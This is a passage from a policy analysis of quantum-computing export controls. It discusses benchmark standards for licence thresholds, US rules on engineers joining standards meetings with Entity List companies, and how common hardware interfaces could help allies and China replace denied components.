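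Standards for terminology and benchmarks should help export controls, for example by defining what counts as a "working" qubit. Error rates also depend on the test. Suppose a 120-qubit machine has an average two-qubit error of 0.09 per cent when engineers test one pair of qubits at a time, and 0.13 per cent when they run many gates at once. A machine of that size needs a licence if its error is 0.1 per cent or lower, so this one needs a licence under the first method but not the second. An agreed test would give exporters in every partner country the same answer, and a rival would learn little from it about building a quantum computer.

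### How American export rules treat standards meetings

To agree on a standard, engineers have to explain why one design works and another doesn't, which may involve sharing controlled know-how. This problem became urgent in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei, a Chinese company heavily involved in standards for 5G mobile networks, on the Entity List. An American engineer who pointed out a flaw in a proposal could be releasing controlled technology to Huawei staff in the meeting.

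The Commerce Department responded that month with a temporary general licence that allowed some work with Huawei on 5G standards, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). This didn't end the uncertainty. Baker McKenzie (2024) report concerns that the early changes could weaken American companies' participation and leadership in global standards bodies. If American engineers stayed away or kept silent, their Chinese competitors would have more influence over the standards.

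In September 2022 BIS widened the permission to everyone on the Entity List, for certain technology and software, provided that the participants intended to publish the standard (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls Further Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*). In July 2024, seven weeks before the quantum rule, BIS took such releases out of the regulations altogether (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role*, 2024). The agency wanted to keep both the controls and companies' worries about complying with them from holding back American participation.

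This exemption may help quantum engineers less than its purpose suggests, because it covers only certain technology and software. The 2022 permission was mostly limited to items not on the control list, items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, and some encryption. If the 2024 exemption has the same limits, it doesn't cover know-how for making a listed qubit chip or amplifier, because BIS also controls it for national security and regional stability reasons. An engineer discussing that know-how with a Chinese delegate would then need another legal basis, such as the exclusion for published information.

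Most interface standards don't need to explain how to make the equipment they connect. A standard can specify a cable's connector, its signal strength and the heat it may carry without describing how to build the amplifier at the end of it. BIS could still help by stating clearly which quantum discussions the rules allow. Otherwise, cautious company lawyers may keep engineers out of meetings they are allowed to attend.

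### Common interfaces make denied parts easier to replace

Common interfaces would make the layers of the quantum stack more separate in practice, so that a laboratory could buy its refrigerator, electronics and processor from different companies. If ten companies make refrigerators and eight make control electronics, engineers may have to work out 80 combinations. With one common interface, each company adapts its product once, for a total of 18 adaptations.

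Allied companies would benefit a great deal. A start-up could sell one good component without building a whole computer, and its customers could replace a supplier that closed or stopped exporting. That would also reduce China's leverage over Western companies that buy parts from it.

Chinese laboratories would benefit in the same way. To replace a denied part, engineers must make or find a substitute and then fit it into the machine. Suppose a laboratory needs 24 months to get a good Chinese refrigerator and another 12 to redesign the mounts, wiring and software around it. A common interface that cuts the second stage to two months would reduce the delay from 36 months to 26. It would also help Chinese component makers find foreign customers, whose orders could pay for better products.

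The effect of standard interfaces depends on why a part is hard to replace. The heat-storing materials in refrigerator coolers are difficult to manufacture, and a standard connector wouldn't help anyone make them. Control electronics have more suppliers, so more of the delay in replacing them may come from getting them to work with the rest of the machine. As interfaces become standard, the substitutability score in the Quantum Criticality Index should improve for electronics and cabling but hardly change for the heat-storing materials.

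Common interfaces could also weaken the controls. Entry 4A906 covers control devices "specially designed" for a listed computer. Under American rules, a component generally does not count as "specially designed" if it is equivalent to one already in production for an uncontrolled product. A standard control unit that works with both an uncontrolled 50-qubit machine and a controlled 500-qubit machine might not need a licence under this entry. BIS could fix this by setting a performance limit for the unit, such as the number of qubits it can control at once.

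Kop nevertheless puts standards close to the centre of the proposal. In the 2026 article, Kop calls for "standards-first interoperability" and applies the LSI test to standards and certification as well as to export controls. If the United States and its allies write standards that the rest of the world wants to use, they gain influence without having to refuse many exports. Kop also warns that too much secrecy would harm publication, standards leadership and new companies, and could split the world into two incompatible technology systems separated by a "Silicon Curtain".

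The approach works well for post-quantum encryption. Each organisation that adopts a sound method becomes less vulnerable to a code-breaking computer, and its suppliers and customers become safer too. The allies can protect their own systems without keeping the method from China. They may lose some ability to read Chinese messages, but that is a minor loss if their own secrets are safe.

For hardware, Kop's two aims partly conflict. The article calls for interoperable systems but also for denying China some cryogenics and specialised lasers by default. Governments can do both only when the denied part is hard to make, not just hard to connect. A new interface could also make an existing control fail the LSI test, because a control that once caused a useful delay may no longer be sufficient. Officials would need to check what standards committees are planning before deciding that something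 is a chokepoint.

Allied countries could instead write interface standards among themselves and keep them private. But the American exemption covers only standards that are public or intended for publication, so companies would have to check whether they needed licences even to discuss a private one. Chinese companies already make refrigerators and many other components, and could agree on their own interface. Buyers elsewhere would then have to choose between the two systems and might pick the cheaper one.

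Engineers have a reason to wait too, because an interface designed around today's dilution refrigerators could be obsolete before many companies adopt it. It is safer to start with standards for vocabulary and benchmarks, since regulators need them anyway. Interface standards could come next for parts that Chinese companies already make well, because the controls on those parts now cause little delay.
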